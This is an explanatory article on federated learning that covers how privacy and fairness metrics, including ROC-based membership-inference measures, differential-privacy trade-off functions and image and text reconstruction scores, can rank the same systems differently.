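# Privacy and fairness metrics in federated learning, and why they rank the same systems differently

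## Federated learning and what an evaluation of it has to measure

Federated learning is a way of training one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called *clients*, such as hospitals, banks or phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central *server*. The server combines them into a single model that all the clients can use.

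Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016. They wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps by learning from what people type and photograph, without copying that material to a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) set out an algorithm for doing this. Google later used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, and Apple built a similar system for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals and banks have another reason to be interested, because confidentiality rules often stop them from pooling their records.

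### One round of training

The most widely used procedure is still the one from 2016, federated averaging. It runs in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its weights).
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often going through the data several times, and so ends up with slightly different weights.
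3. Each client sends its new weights, or the difference from the old ones, back to the server. This message is the client's *update*.
4. The server averages what it has received, counting each client in proportion to how many records it holds. The average is the model for the next round.

If client 1 holds n₁ records and returns weights w₁, client 2 holds n₂ and returns w₂, and so on, and n is the number of records they hold between them, the new model is

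(n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + (n₃/n) w₃ + …

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and they return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for one model parameter. The server weights each value by the hospital's number of records and sets the parameter to 0.34, whereas a plain average would give 0.53. It uses this weighting because training aims for the lowest average error per record. As a result, a small hospital has little influence on the shared model, even if its patients are unlike those of the other hospitals.

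Averaging the weights of separately trained networks fails when the networks start from different random weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had different starting weights, but did better on the full set of images than either network alone when they had the same ones. Federated averaging gives every client the same starting weights in each round. The long stretch of local training in step 2 is meant to reduce communication. In the 2016 experiments, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with clients that report back after every training step.

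### Hospitals and phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two scales of federation. *Cross-silo* federation joins a few organisations, typically between 2 and 100, while *cross-device* federation joins phones or similar devices, possibly billions of them.

A hospital in a small federation is nearly always online, can be identified by the server, and can take part in every round. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of what such members can gain. The study simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payments and its own mix of fraud types. It scored the models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls both when a model misses fraud and when it raises false alarms. Models trained by individual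 banks averaged 0.643, the federated model reached 0.903, and a model trained on all the banks' pooled data reached 0.925. The size of the gain may differ in practice because real fraudsters, unlike synthetic ones, adapt.

A phone typically joins training only while it is charging, idle and on wi-fi, and it may never join again. In one run for Google's Gboard keyboard, which Daly and colleagues report as a baseline, 6,500 phones took part in each of 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average. Phones that were available often, or at hours when few others were, had a better chance of selection. The people whose phones supplied the training data were therefore not a random sample of the keyboard's users.

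On either scale, the clients' data differ in whom they describe and how they were labelled. This is called *heterogeneity*, or in many papers "non-IID data", short for data that are not independent and identically distributed. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, 63 on average against 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. In Indiana, curators labelled the X-rays by reading the radiologists' reports by hand, while the labels for the other two sets came from two different pieces of text-reading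 software. The study was not federated, but a federation would bring together hospitals like these.

### Who can see what

Keeping data on users' devices limits what others can learn, but it does not by itself guarantee privacy, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote to the original paper. If a simple text model represents a message by the words in it, and a phone sends the total update computed from everything its owner has typed, the update's nonzero entries show exactly which words the owner used. Updates from larger networks, and sums of updates over many users, are harder to read this way, though attacks on them exist too.

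The opposite claim still appears in the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), which says that updates do not reflect personal information about users, although much of the survey concerns attacks that extract it. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority are more careful. In the briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), they warn against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous, and ask for a case-by-case assessment.

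How much anyone can learn depends on where they stand. The table follows the list of possible attackers in Avent and colleagues.

| Observer | What this observer can see |
|---|---|
| The server | Every update that clients send, in every round |
| Another client | The shared model at the start of each round that the client joins |
| Engineers and analysts | The finished model, and sometimes a series of earlier versions from several training runs |
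| An outsider | The finished model's answers to any question put to it; also its weights, if the outsider can take apart a device that carries it |

Researchers also consider whether the observer will interfere with training. An *honest-but-curious* server follows the agreed procedure but analyzes what it receives. A malicious server may also tamper with the training to make clients reveal more.

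*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any single one. Google has used it in training Gboard models. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) states its guarantee for an honest-but-curious server. The protocol does not protect against an outsider who queries the finished model, which may still reveal records from its training data. Nor does it help much in a very small federation. If only two hospitals take part, either can subtract its own contribution from the new average and recover the other's, whereas one of 6,500 phones would recover only the combined contribution of the other 6,499.

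Google has since changed this arrangement. In the system that Daly and colleagues presented in September 2026, phones encrypt the training data and upload it to secure server hardware that decrypts it only for programs on a public list. The company running the server cannot read the data, and outsiders can inspect the programs. In 2019 Avent and colleagues had called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred" to sending updates, because a failure of the hardware would expose far more. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage co-wrote both papers. The change may well be worth it, since it gives outsiders their first way to check Google's privacy claims, but it requires trusting the makers of the chips instead of the server's operator. Most published attacks and measurements concern the older arrangement, in which participants keep their records and send updates.

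*Differential privacy* is a different kind of protection, which limits what the released results can reveal. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record, or all of one client's data, can change those results, and engineers meet it by adding random noise during training. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, define the limit and are together called the *privacy budget*. A smaller epsilon means a stricter limit.

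### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

Many measures of privacy and fairness rest on the same two rates. Suppose a model scores each of 1,000 X-rays for how likely it is to show pneumonia, and 200 of them actually do while 800 do not. The hospital flags every X-ray that scores above a threshold it chooses.

| Threshold | Flagged among the 200 with pneumonia | Flagged among the 800 without | True positive rate | False positive rate |
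|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 4 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 150 | 40 | 75% | 5% |
| Loose | 180 | 240 | 90% | 30% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of real positives that are flagged. At the medium threshold, it is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of real negatives that are flagged, which at the same threshold is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

The same counts can also describe an attack. In this case, the 1,000 items are patient records, 200 of which were in the model's training data, and an attacker scores each record for how likely it is to have been in that data. At the medium threshold, the attacker identifies 75% of the training records and wrongly picks out 5% of the others. The arithmetic is the same as for the hospital's pneumonia model, but the hospital wants a different result. It wants the pneumonia model in the top left corner of the graph, with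 many true positives and few false positives, and it wants the attacker to do no better than chance.

The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so the three rows of the table are three points on one curve. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal because it flags the same share of positives as of negatives. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

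Neither rate depends on how common positives are, but the share of flags that are correct does. At a hospital like Mount Sinai, where about a third of X-rays show pneumonia, 89% of the flags at the medium threshold would be correct. With the same two rates at the NIH, where only about one in a hundred X-rays shows pneumonia, 15% would be.

Heterogeneity can also inflate the area under the curve. Zech and colleagues tested a model that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It scored 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays because most of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, but within either hospital it could do no better than chance. A neural network trained on both hospitals' data showed a milder form of the same effect, scoring 0.931 on the combined X-rays but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. All three scores are correct,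 but a reader who saw only the first would overestimate how well the network ranks patients within either hospital.

### Beyond average accuracy

Federated training can work well on average and still help some members more than others. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, researchers trained models on records from six HIV clinics in Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Haiti and Mexico. The federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled records in all four prediction tasks. Each clinic's gain depended on its size and on how much its patients differed from those at the other clinics.

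The same applies to groups of people within and across clients. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* uses hip X-rays from five American clinics. One clinic contributed 157 Black and 56 White participants, and another contributed 5 Black and 124 White participants. An error rate for Black participants over the whole federation would depend heavily on the first clinic and hardly at all on the second. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate true positive rate for each group at each client.

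Standard evaluations of federated learning have been slow to include fairness. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the goals that researchers test for into utility, efficiency, and security and privacy, with no category for fairness. Yet a hospital deciding whether to join a federation needs to know how accurate the shared model will be, what it will cost to train, how much information will leak and to whom, and which people the model treats worse than others.

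## When two metrics must agree and when they can reverse a ranking

Testing a federated system produces many numbers. An attack has a true positive rate at every false positive rate, and the model has an error rate for every group at every client. A metric reduces these to one number, such as the area under a ROC curve or the accuracy at the worst-served client, so that a hospital can rank two systems. Different metrics discard different information, so two metrics can rank the same two systems in opposite order, which is called a *ranking reversal*.

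Metrics cannot reverse the ranking of two systems if one *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good at every point of the comparison. For privacy, this means that the attacker's ROC curve against the dominating system is never above the curve against the other system. Any metric that can only rise with leakage then ranks the systems the same way, or ties them where the curves touch. If the curves cross, metrics can disagree.

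The same rule applies to the model's own decisions, where a higher curve is better. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that if one model's ROC curve dominates another's, so does its precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the true positive rate. The areas under the two kinds of curve therefore rank the models the same way. If the curves cross, the areas can disagree, and according to *Resolving power* (2023) the precision-recall area then favours the model that does better at low false positive rates. According to *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023), a model whose curve lies completely above another's also makes decisions of greater practical value, but there is no general answer when the curves cross.

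A model whose curve dominates another's can still rank below it when each model uses its own threshold. Even two models with identical ROC curves can differ in accuracy or F1 because one hospital has set its threshold badly.

### Two attack curves that cross

Suppose an attacker tries to find out which records two systems were trained on. System A has memorised a few records so thoroughly that the attacker identifies 5% of members with certainty. The attacker learns nothing about the remaining records and has to guess. Guessing "member" for a given share of them catches that share of the remaining members and wrongly flags the same share of non-members, so

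true positive rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × false positive rate

System B reveals nobody's membership with certainty but leaks a weak hint about everyone's. The attacker's test flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. By randomly removing or adding flags, the attacker can achieve any pair of false positive and true positive rates on the line segments from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.6) and from there to (1, 1).

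The area under A's curve is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525. The area under B's curve is 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60, where 0.12 is the triangle up to a false positive rate of 0.4 and 0.48 is the rest. By this measure, B looks leakier.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the order reverses. The true positive rate is about 5.1% for A and 1.5 × 0.1% = 0.15% for B. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attacker who accepts ten false alarms would identify about 510 members of A's training data and 15 of B's.

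The curves cross where 0.05 + 0.95x = 1.5x, at a false positive rate of about 9%. A's curve is higher below that rate, and B's is higher above it. About 98% of the area between B's curve and the diagonal lies to the right of the crossing, so the area under the curve depends very little on the region where A is worse. That area measures how well the attacker can rank members above non-members overall, while the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate measures how many people the attacker can identify almost without error.

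Attacks on real models show the same pattern. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, each had an area of about 0.81. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, one found 2.76% of members and the other 0.11%. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), the ranking reversed on the same photographs. An attack called RMIA had the larger area, but one using quantile regression found more members at low false positive rates.

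### The Blackwell theorem

Differential privacy has an exact version of the dominance rule that applies to the best possible attack, whereas a measured ROC curve shows only what one attack achieved. The attacker sees the result of training, knows how likely each result would be with either of two datasets that differ in a single record, and tries to tell which one was used. For each false positive rate, the *trade-off function* gives the lowest false negative rate (the share of members missed) that this attacker can reach. *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) explains that this function is the ROC curve of the best possible tests turned upside down.

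The theorem goes back to work by the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, states it for a pair of trade-off functions. One system is at least as leaky as another at every point exactly when someone could convert its output into the other's without going back to the data. So an attacker facing the leakier system can do the conversion and then run any attack that works on the other one. Su treats it as a basic requirement that processing an output must never increase its measured leakage, and every measure that meets this requirement must agree with the theorem's ranking.

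Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, give three equivalent conditions for one system to be at least as leaky as another:

1. At every false positive rate, the attacker's lowest false negative rate is at least as low against the leakier system.
2. For every epsilon, the leakier system needs a delta at least as large.
3. For every prior belief that the attacker may hold about whether the record was in the data, the attacker's lowest possible chance of error is at least as small against the leakier system.

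Epsilon and delta come in because a differential privacy guarantee requires every attack to satisfy

true positive rate ≤ e^epsilon × false positive rate + delta

The delta that a system needs at a given epsilon is therefore the maximum height of its ROC curve above the line e^epsilon × false positive rate. The conditions are equivalent, so if two systems' trade-off functions cross, the other two comparisons cross as well. Systems A and B show this if their curves describe the best attack on a single record. A would then reveal the record's presence outright one time in twenty.

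| Measure | System A | System B | Looks leakier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.525 | 0.60 | B |
| True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | 5.1% | 0.15% | A |
| Delta needed at epsilon 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | B |
| Delta needed at epsilon 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | A |
| Attacker's lowest error if membership is 50% likely beforehand | 47.5% | 40% | B |
| Attacker's lowest error if membership is 10% likely beforehand | 9.5% | 10% | A |

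In the last row, only one candidate in ten is a member, so an attacker who always answers "not a member" is wrong 10% of the time. The evidence from B is too weak to change that answer for any candidate, so the error stays at 10%. A lets the attacker identify a few members with certainty, which lowers the error to 9.5%.

The theorem gives no ranking for such a pair. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) therefore calls the ordering partial, and Kaissis and colleagues consider crossing curves the norm, even between systems with the same privacy budget. They compare two standard kinds of noise, Gaussian, which follows the normal bell curve, and Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The noise is added to a number that one person's record can change by at most 1. Gaussian noise protects slightly better if the attacker starts out thinking that the person's record is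 about as likely to be in the data as not. For most other prior beliefs, Laplace noise protects better, by up to 3.4 percentage points of attacker error. They calculate this figure with the Delta-divergence, their measure for crossing curves.

A family of metrics can agree on a ranking even when neither system dominates the other. Rényi divergences, which many privacy calculations use, measure how far apart the outputs from the two datasets are, with a separate value for each "order" above 1. Su gives a counterexample in which one system releases a 0 or a 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added, and the other releases the true digit with probability 73% and the wrong one otherwise. Every Rényi divergence of order above 1 ranks the second system as safer. But the first is safer when measured by how far an attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate, which is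 at most 38 percentage points for the first system and 46 for the second.

### Five causes of a reversal

Crossing curves are only one reason why two evaluations may rank the same systems differently. The main causes are these:

1. *A different point on the curve.* One metric compares the systems at a false positive rate of 0.1% and another at 20%, with a crossing in between.
2. *A different way of averaging.* A mean over all clients can rise while the worst-served client loses, and an average per record gives large clients more weight than an average per client does.
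3. *A different population or unit.* One metric pools all patients while another looks within each hospital, or one concerns a single record and the other everything that a client holds.
4. *A weak measuring instrument.* If an attack finds nothing, the system may be safe or the attack may be poor.
5. *Sampling noise that only looks like a reversal.* With few test records or training runs, chance alone can put two similar systems in either order.

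*From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports a large reversal between mean and worst-client accuracy. The experiments trained image classifiers for 20 clients in 11 set-ups, using methods that give each client a partly personal model. FedBABU had a mean client accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 83.4% for a simpler baseline with a shared network and a private final layer for each client. For the worst-served client, however, FedBABU averaged 55.3% and the baseline 77.0%. Both metrics rise whenever every client does better, so their disagreement proves that neither method was better for every client in every set-up.

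*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* points out that a model whose curve dominates another's over the whole population may still do worse on a subgroup. A federation that compares two models on pooled records therefore cannot assume that the better one overall is also better at each hospital.

Weak instruments and sampling noise are harder to recognise because they are not visible in the metric's definition. Both appear in a 2025 exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which four clients trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from their genes. The models had three versions: one without privacy noise, one with a loose privacy budget (epsilon 200) and one with a stricter budget (epsilon 10). *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026)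 tested two attacks on one client's model, using 13 members and 103 non-members. The first attack, a simplified version of LiRA, used only the model's error on each record. The second combined that error with the outputs of seven simpler attacks.

| Members found, out of 13, with at most one false alarm | Simplified LiRA | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 12 | 6 |
| Epsilon 200 | 0 | 4 |
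| Epsilon 10 | 0 | 0 |

The combined attack shows that the loose budget protects less well than the strict one, a difference the simplified LiRA does not detect. Without noise, however, the combined attack found half as many members as the simplified LiRA. An evaluator who wants to rank the three versions should run both attacks and take the stronger result for each version.

The sample is too small for precise rates. Each member found adds 7.7 percentage points to the true positive rate, and a 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 13 runs from about 9% to 61%. In another part of the exercise, contestants had to work out which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. One competing attack was right on 26.0% of them without noise, 19.2% at epsilon 200 and 27.4% at epsilon 10. Random answers would score about 26%, and the difference between 26.0% and 27.4% is a single record, so these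 scores are little evidence that the strictest budget leaked the most. The combined attack scored 53.4%, 38.4% and 24.7% at the same three settings, falling as the privacy budget tightened, as expected.

### When everyone does better and the gap grows

When one system dominates another, metrics are guaranteed to agree only if they never worsen when every group or client does better. Metrics that measure the gap between groups or clients don't meet this condition. Suppose a cancer-screening model finds 70% of cancers in one group of patients and 60% in another, and a new model finds 85% and 65%. The new model is better for both groups, but the gap between their true positive rates grows from 10 to 20 percentage points. A hospital that chose the model with the smaller gap would keep the old one and miss more cancers in both groups.

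Comparisons between clients have the same problem. *FeDABoost* (2025) uses a common definition from federated learning, which counts one model as fairer than another if its performance varies less across clients. A model that performs equally badly for every client would score perfectly, so *FeDABoost* also aims for a lower average loss.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses "levelling down" to mean closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. In the paper's example, a lung-cancer model misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient. The paper also reports levelling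 down in its runs of standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In those examples, the disadvantaged group gained while the advantaged group lost, and a report of the gap alone would have hidden that loss.

Tightening a limit on the gap between two groups can leave both with fewer favourable decisions than before. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves this for support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, and measures a group's welfare by how many of its members receive the favourable decision. Tightening the limit does not always have this effect, but because it can, a smaller gap does not prove that either group is better off.

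Mittelstadt and colleagues object to choosing models by the gap alone, but they still find gaps useful as a warning that a system may be harming one group more than another. *Positive-Sum Fairness* (Belhadj, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a dominance rule for medical AI, under which a better-performing model may have a wider gap as long as no subgroup does worse than before. Applying this rule requires each group's rate under both models, because the gaps alone cannot show whether any group does worse.

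## Measuring how much of the training data can be reconstructed

A *reconstruction attack* tries to rebuild training data from what a client sends or from the finished model. In federated learning, the main concern is attacks on clients' updates. Researchers measure this leakage by trying to reconstruct data they already have and scoring how closely the result matches the original. The score depends on the system, the quality of the attack, and how similarity is defined.

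### How an update can reveal data

During training, a client calculates a *gradient*, which gives how much and in which direction each weight should change to reduce the model's error on the client's records. In the simplest kind of layer, the records can be calculated from the gradient with simple arithmetic. Suppose a neuron multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The gradient for each weight is then its pixel multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. If the pixels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the number is 0.1, the gradients are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives back the pixels.

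If two pictures activate the same neuron, the division gives a mixture of both, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. Most image networks also begin with other kinds of layer, so an attacker usually has to search for the picture. In *gradient inversion*, the attacker starts from random noise, calculates the gradient this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the client's. The search can fail because many different pictures have nearly the same gradient. It is also harder if the client trains for many steps, because the update then adds up gradients from a model that changed at each step.

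### Scoring a reconstructed picture

The simplest score is the *mean squared error* (MSE). For an original with pixels x₁ to xₙ and a reconstruction with pixels y₁ to yₙ,

MSE = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n

The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. A lower MSE or a higher PSNR means a closer match, which evaluators treat as a worse leak.

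Neither formula accounts for what the picture shows. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, and one attack returns an otherwise faithful copy of a patient's photograph with every pixel too bright by 0.2. Its MSE is 0.2² = 0.04. Another attack returns a flat grey rectangle with the photograph's average brightness. Its MSE is the variance of the original's pixels, say 0.03, which is lower than the copy's.

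| Reconstruction | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy, brightened by 0.2 | 0.04 | 14.0 dB | 0.92 |
| Flat grey rectangle | 0.03 | 15.2 dB | 0.03 |

Both MSE and PSNR rate the useless rectangle as the worse leak. The last column gives the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical pictures. It ranks this pair correctly. (The values are for an original with an average brightness of 0.4, treated as a single window; in practice SSIM averages over many small windows.)

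MSE and PSNR always rank reconstructions of a single picture the same way, but their averages over several pictures can rank systems differently. If the attack on system C gives MSEs of 0.01 and 0.09 on two pictures, and the attack on system D gives 0.04 on both, the average MSE is 0.05 for C and 0.04 for D, so D looks leakier. The average PSNR is 15.2 dB for C and 14.0 dB for D, so C looks leakier. PSNR gives more weight to C's one good reconstruction, though any average can hide the worst case.

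Two other common scores use features that a neural network learned from large collections of images. *Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) measures the distance between the features of the original and the reconstruction, so a low value means a close match. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares two whole sets of images by the average and spread of their features. FID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so an attack that generates convincing faces of people not in the training data can still score well.

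### Scoring reconstructed text

Evaluators usually score reconstructed text by counting the words it shares with the original. BLEU measures how many of the reconstruction's sequences of one to four words also occur in the original. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) combines such scores with the frequency of perfect reconstructions, and argues that the true leakage lies between the strict and partial measures.

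Word overlap can overstate or understate what an attack reveals. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey and re-evaluation of gradient inversion, gives the example of "The cat is on the mat" reconstructed as "The cat is on the hat". Five of the six words are right, but the meaning has changed. Conversely, an attack that recovers only a patient's name and diagnosis from a thirty-word sentence would score low on overlap and zero on exact recovery, so the true harm would lie outside the range between the two scores.

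### Comparing the scores with human judgement

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) began the systematic criticism of these scores in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* by asking people what they could recognise. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they attacked 14 image classifiers and had annotators label 600 reconstructions per classifier. Five people tried to pick each reconstruction's category from a list of 20, and the majority decided whether it was recognisable. For faces and dog breeds, annotators instead judged whether an original and a reconstruction showed the same person or breed, and some pairs were deliberately mismatched.

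The researchers then ranked the classifiers by each score and by human recognition, and compared the rankings using *Kendall's rank correlation*. This is the share of classifier pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table omits minus signs, which occur only because a lower MSE, LPIPS or FID means more leakage.

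| Score | Agreement with people, CIFAR-100 | Agreement with people, CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MSE | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| SSIM | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| FID | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| SemSim | 0.71 | 0.69 |

FID's 0.56 means it ordered 71 of the 91 pairs of CIFAR-100 classifiers as people did and the other 20 the opposite way. It was the best of the older scores on CIFAR-100, but the worst on three of the other four datasets. In Sun and colleagues' data, LPIPS beat PSNR on only two of the five datasets, although *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the common view that LPIPS matches human perception better than traditional scores do.

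With only 14 classifiers, unrelated rankings would often give correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. SSIM's 0.29 is so close to this that it is barely distinguishable from chance, and the same could be true of the gap between LPIPS and FID on CIFAR-100. The stronger evidence against the older scores is that they don't do well consistently across the five datasets.

*SemSim*, in the last row, is the researchers' own score. They trained a neural network on the annotators' answers to place recognisable reconstructions close to their originals and unrecognisable ones far away. The score is the distance between an original and its reconstruction. SemSim matched people's judgments better than any older score on all five datasets, each time after training on the other four. It also held up on reconstructions from three attacks that had not supplied any of its training data. But it needs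 human labels for training, and Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on pictures very unlike those it was trained on, so a hospital could not assume that it works for X-rays.

Testing whether an image classifier can recognise the reconstructions takes less work than asking people. Sun and colleagues tried two classifiers, which were right on 82% and 65% of ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures. Rankings based on the better one had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgement, and those based on the other only 0.50, so the result depends heavily on the classifier. Classifiers can also recognise things that people cannot. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined attacks on fully trained models and compared the usual classifier test with a language model that can read images. In some set-ups, the classifier test counted as successes up to 99% of the reconstructions that the language model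 classed as failures.

Human recognition is an imperfect standard too. An annotator who identifies a blurred shape as a bicycle has recovered only the category, which an attacker can often infer from the update without reconstructing the image. In a medical record, the sensitive part may be a detail that no general-purpose annotator would look for.

Papers have only partly changed the metrics they use. *DRAG* (2025) uses a version of SSIM, along with LPIPS and another metric that compares learned features, because these are closer to human judgement than MSE or PSNR. *FedPix* (2026), a federated learning method, still measures its resistance to reconstruction with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

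### Language models as judges

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a good score should be a number, give the same result every time, and reflect both how closely reconstructions match individual records and how many different records the attack recovers. Averages of PSNR or SSIM do not meet the last requirement, because an attack that reproduces one training picture a thousand times can score very well. The paper therefore adds *coverage*, the share of training pictures that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction.

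Researchers tested ten attacks, only one of which uses the gradients shared in federated learning. Their most striking result came from Revealer, an attack that uses an image generator to rebuild faces from a trained model. They ran it on models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 pictures. As the training set grew, FID fell from 117 to 93 and SSIM rose from 0.10 to 0.16, both of which suggested more leakage.

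GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, was then shown 1,000 original faces, each with six reconstructions from training sets of different sizes, and asked five times which reconstruction was most similar. The reconstruction from the smallest training set won the vote for 349 faces and the one from the largest for 54, which reverses the earlier ranking. This result fits a separate measurement, in which models trained on fewer pictures had memorised each one more strongly.

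The older scores may have gone wrong partly because they depend on the number of pictures. SSIM compared each reconstruction with its closest match in the training set, and a larger set offers more chances of a close match. FID estimates also tend to fall as the number of pictures rises.

GPT-4o is not a perfect judge either. A score should be consistent, but all five of GPT-4o's answers agreed for only about a third of the faces in the Revealer test. In a test of another attack, two other language models showed the same broad trend, but models can share a bias. Someone who wants a particular result could also exploit the judge. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports attacks that inflated the scores given by all three types of judge it examined.

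### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

A reconstructed image can resemble the original without revealing anything about it. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that combines a client's gradient with a pretrained image generator. When they replaced the gradient with random noise, the generator still produced plausible images of the right category, as long as it was given the label. A score based on general resemblance would count these images as leakage, although almost everything in them came from the generator.

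*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends reporting how much an attack improves on a suitable guess. It also recommends measuring the particular harm, such as whether a reconstructed face can be used to identify the person. An imperfect face may still identify someone, while a high SSIM may come mostly from the background. Du and colleagues show the opposite problem with a reconstructed clock whose outline is visible but whose time is unreadable, which means the attack failed if the time was the secret.

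In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) divide the attack's typical error (the square root of its MSE) by the error of the best guess anyone could make from the general population of pictures. That guess is the average picture, often close to a grey blur. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gained nothing from the training process, and a lower ratio means more leakage.

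If the best guess in the brightness example also had an MSE of 0.03, the grey rectangle would have a ratio of 1, correctly showing no leakage. But the brightened copy would have a ratio of about 1.15, as if the attacker had done worse than guessing, because the ratio is still calculated from MSE. Bourne and Allison therefore let the evaluator choose the features that matter, such as one region of the picture or the features used by LPIPS, and calculate the ratio from those.

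### Batch size, architecture and training stage

The same attack can succeed or fail depending on how clients train. A *batch* is the group of records a client uses for one training step. Larger batches usually make reconstruction harder because the gradient mixes more pictures. Du and colleagues prove that two different batches can share the same gradient if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights. In practice, attacks fail on much smaller batches.

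The number of training steps also affects how well the data can be reconstructed. In one of their tests on four small photographs, LPIPS rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. They consider pictures above 0.1 unrecognisable. A hospital with 6,000 records that trains in batches of 32 takes 188 steps to go through its data once, but a phone with a handful of examples may take only one or two.

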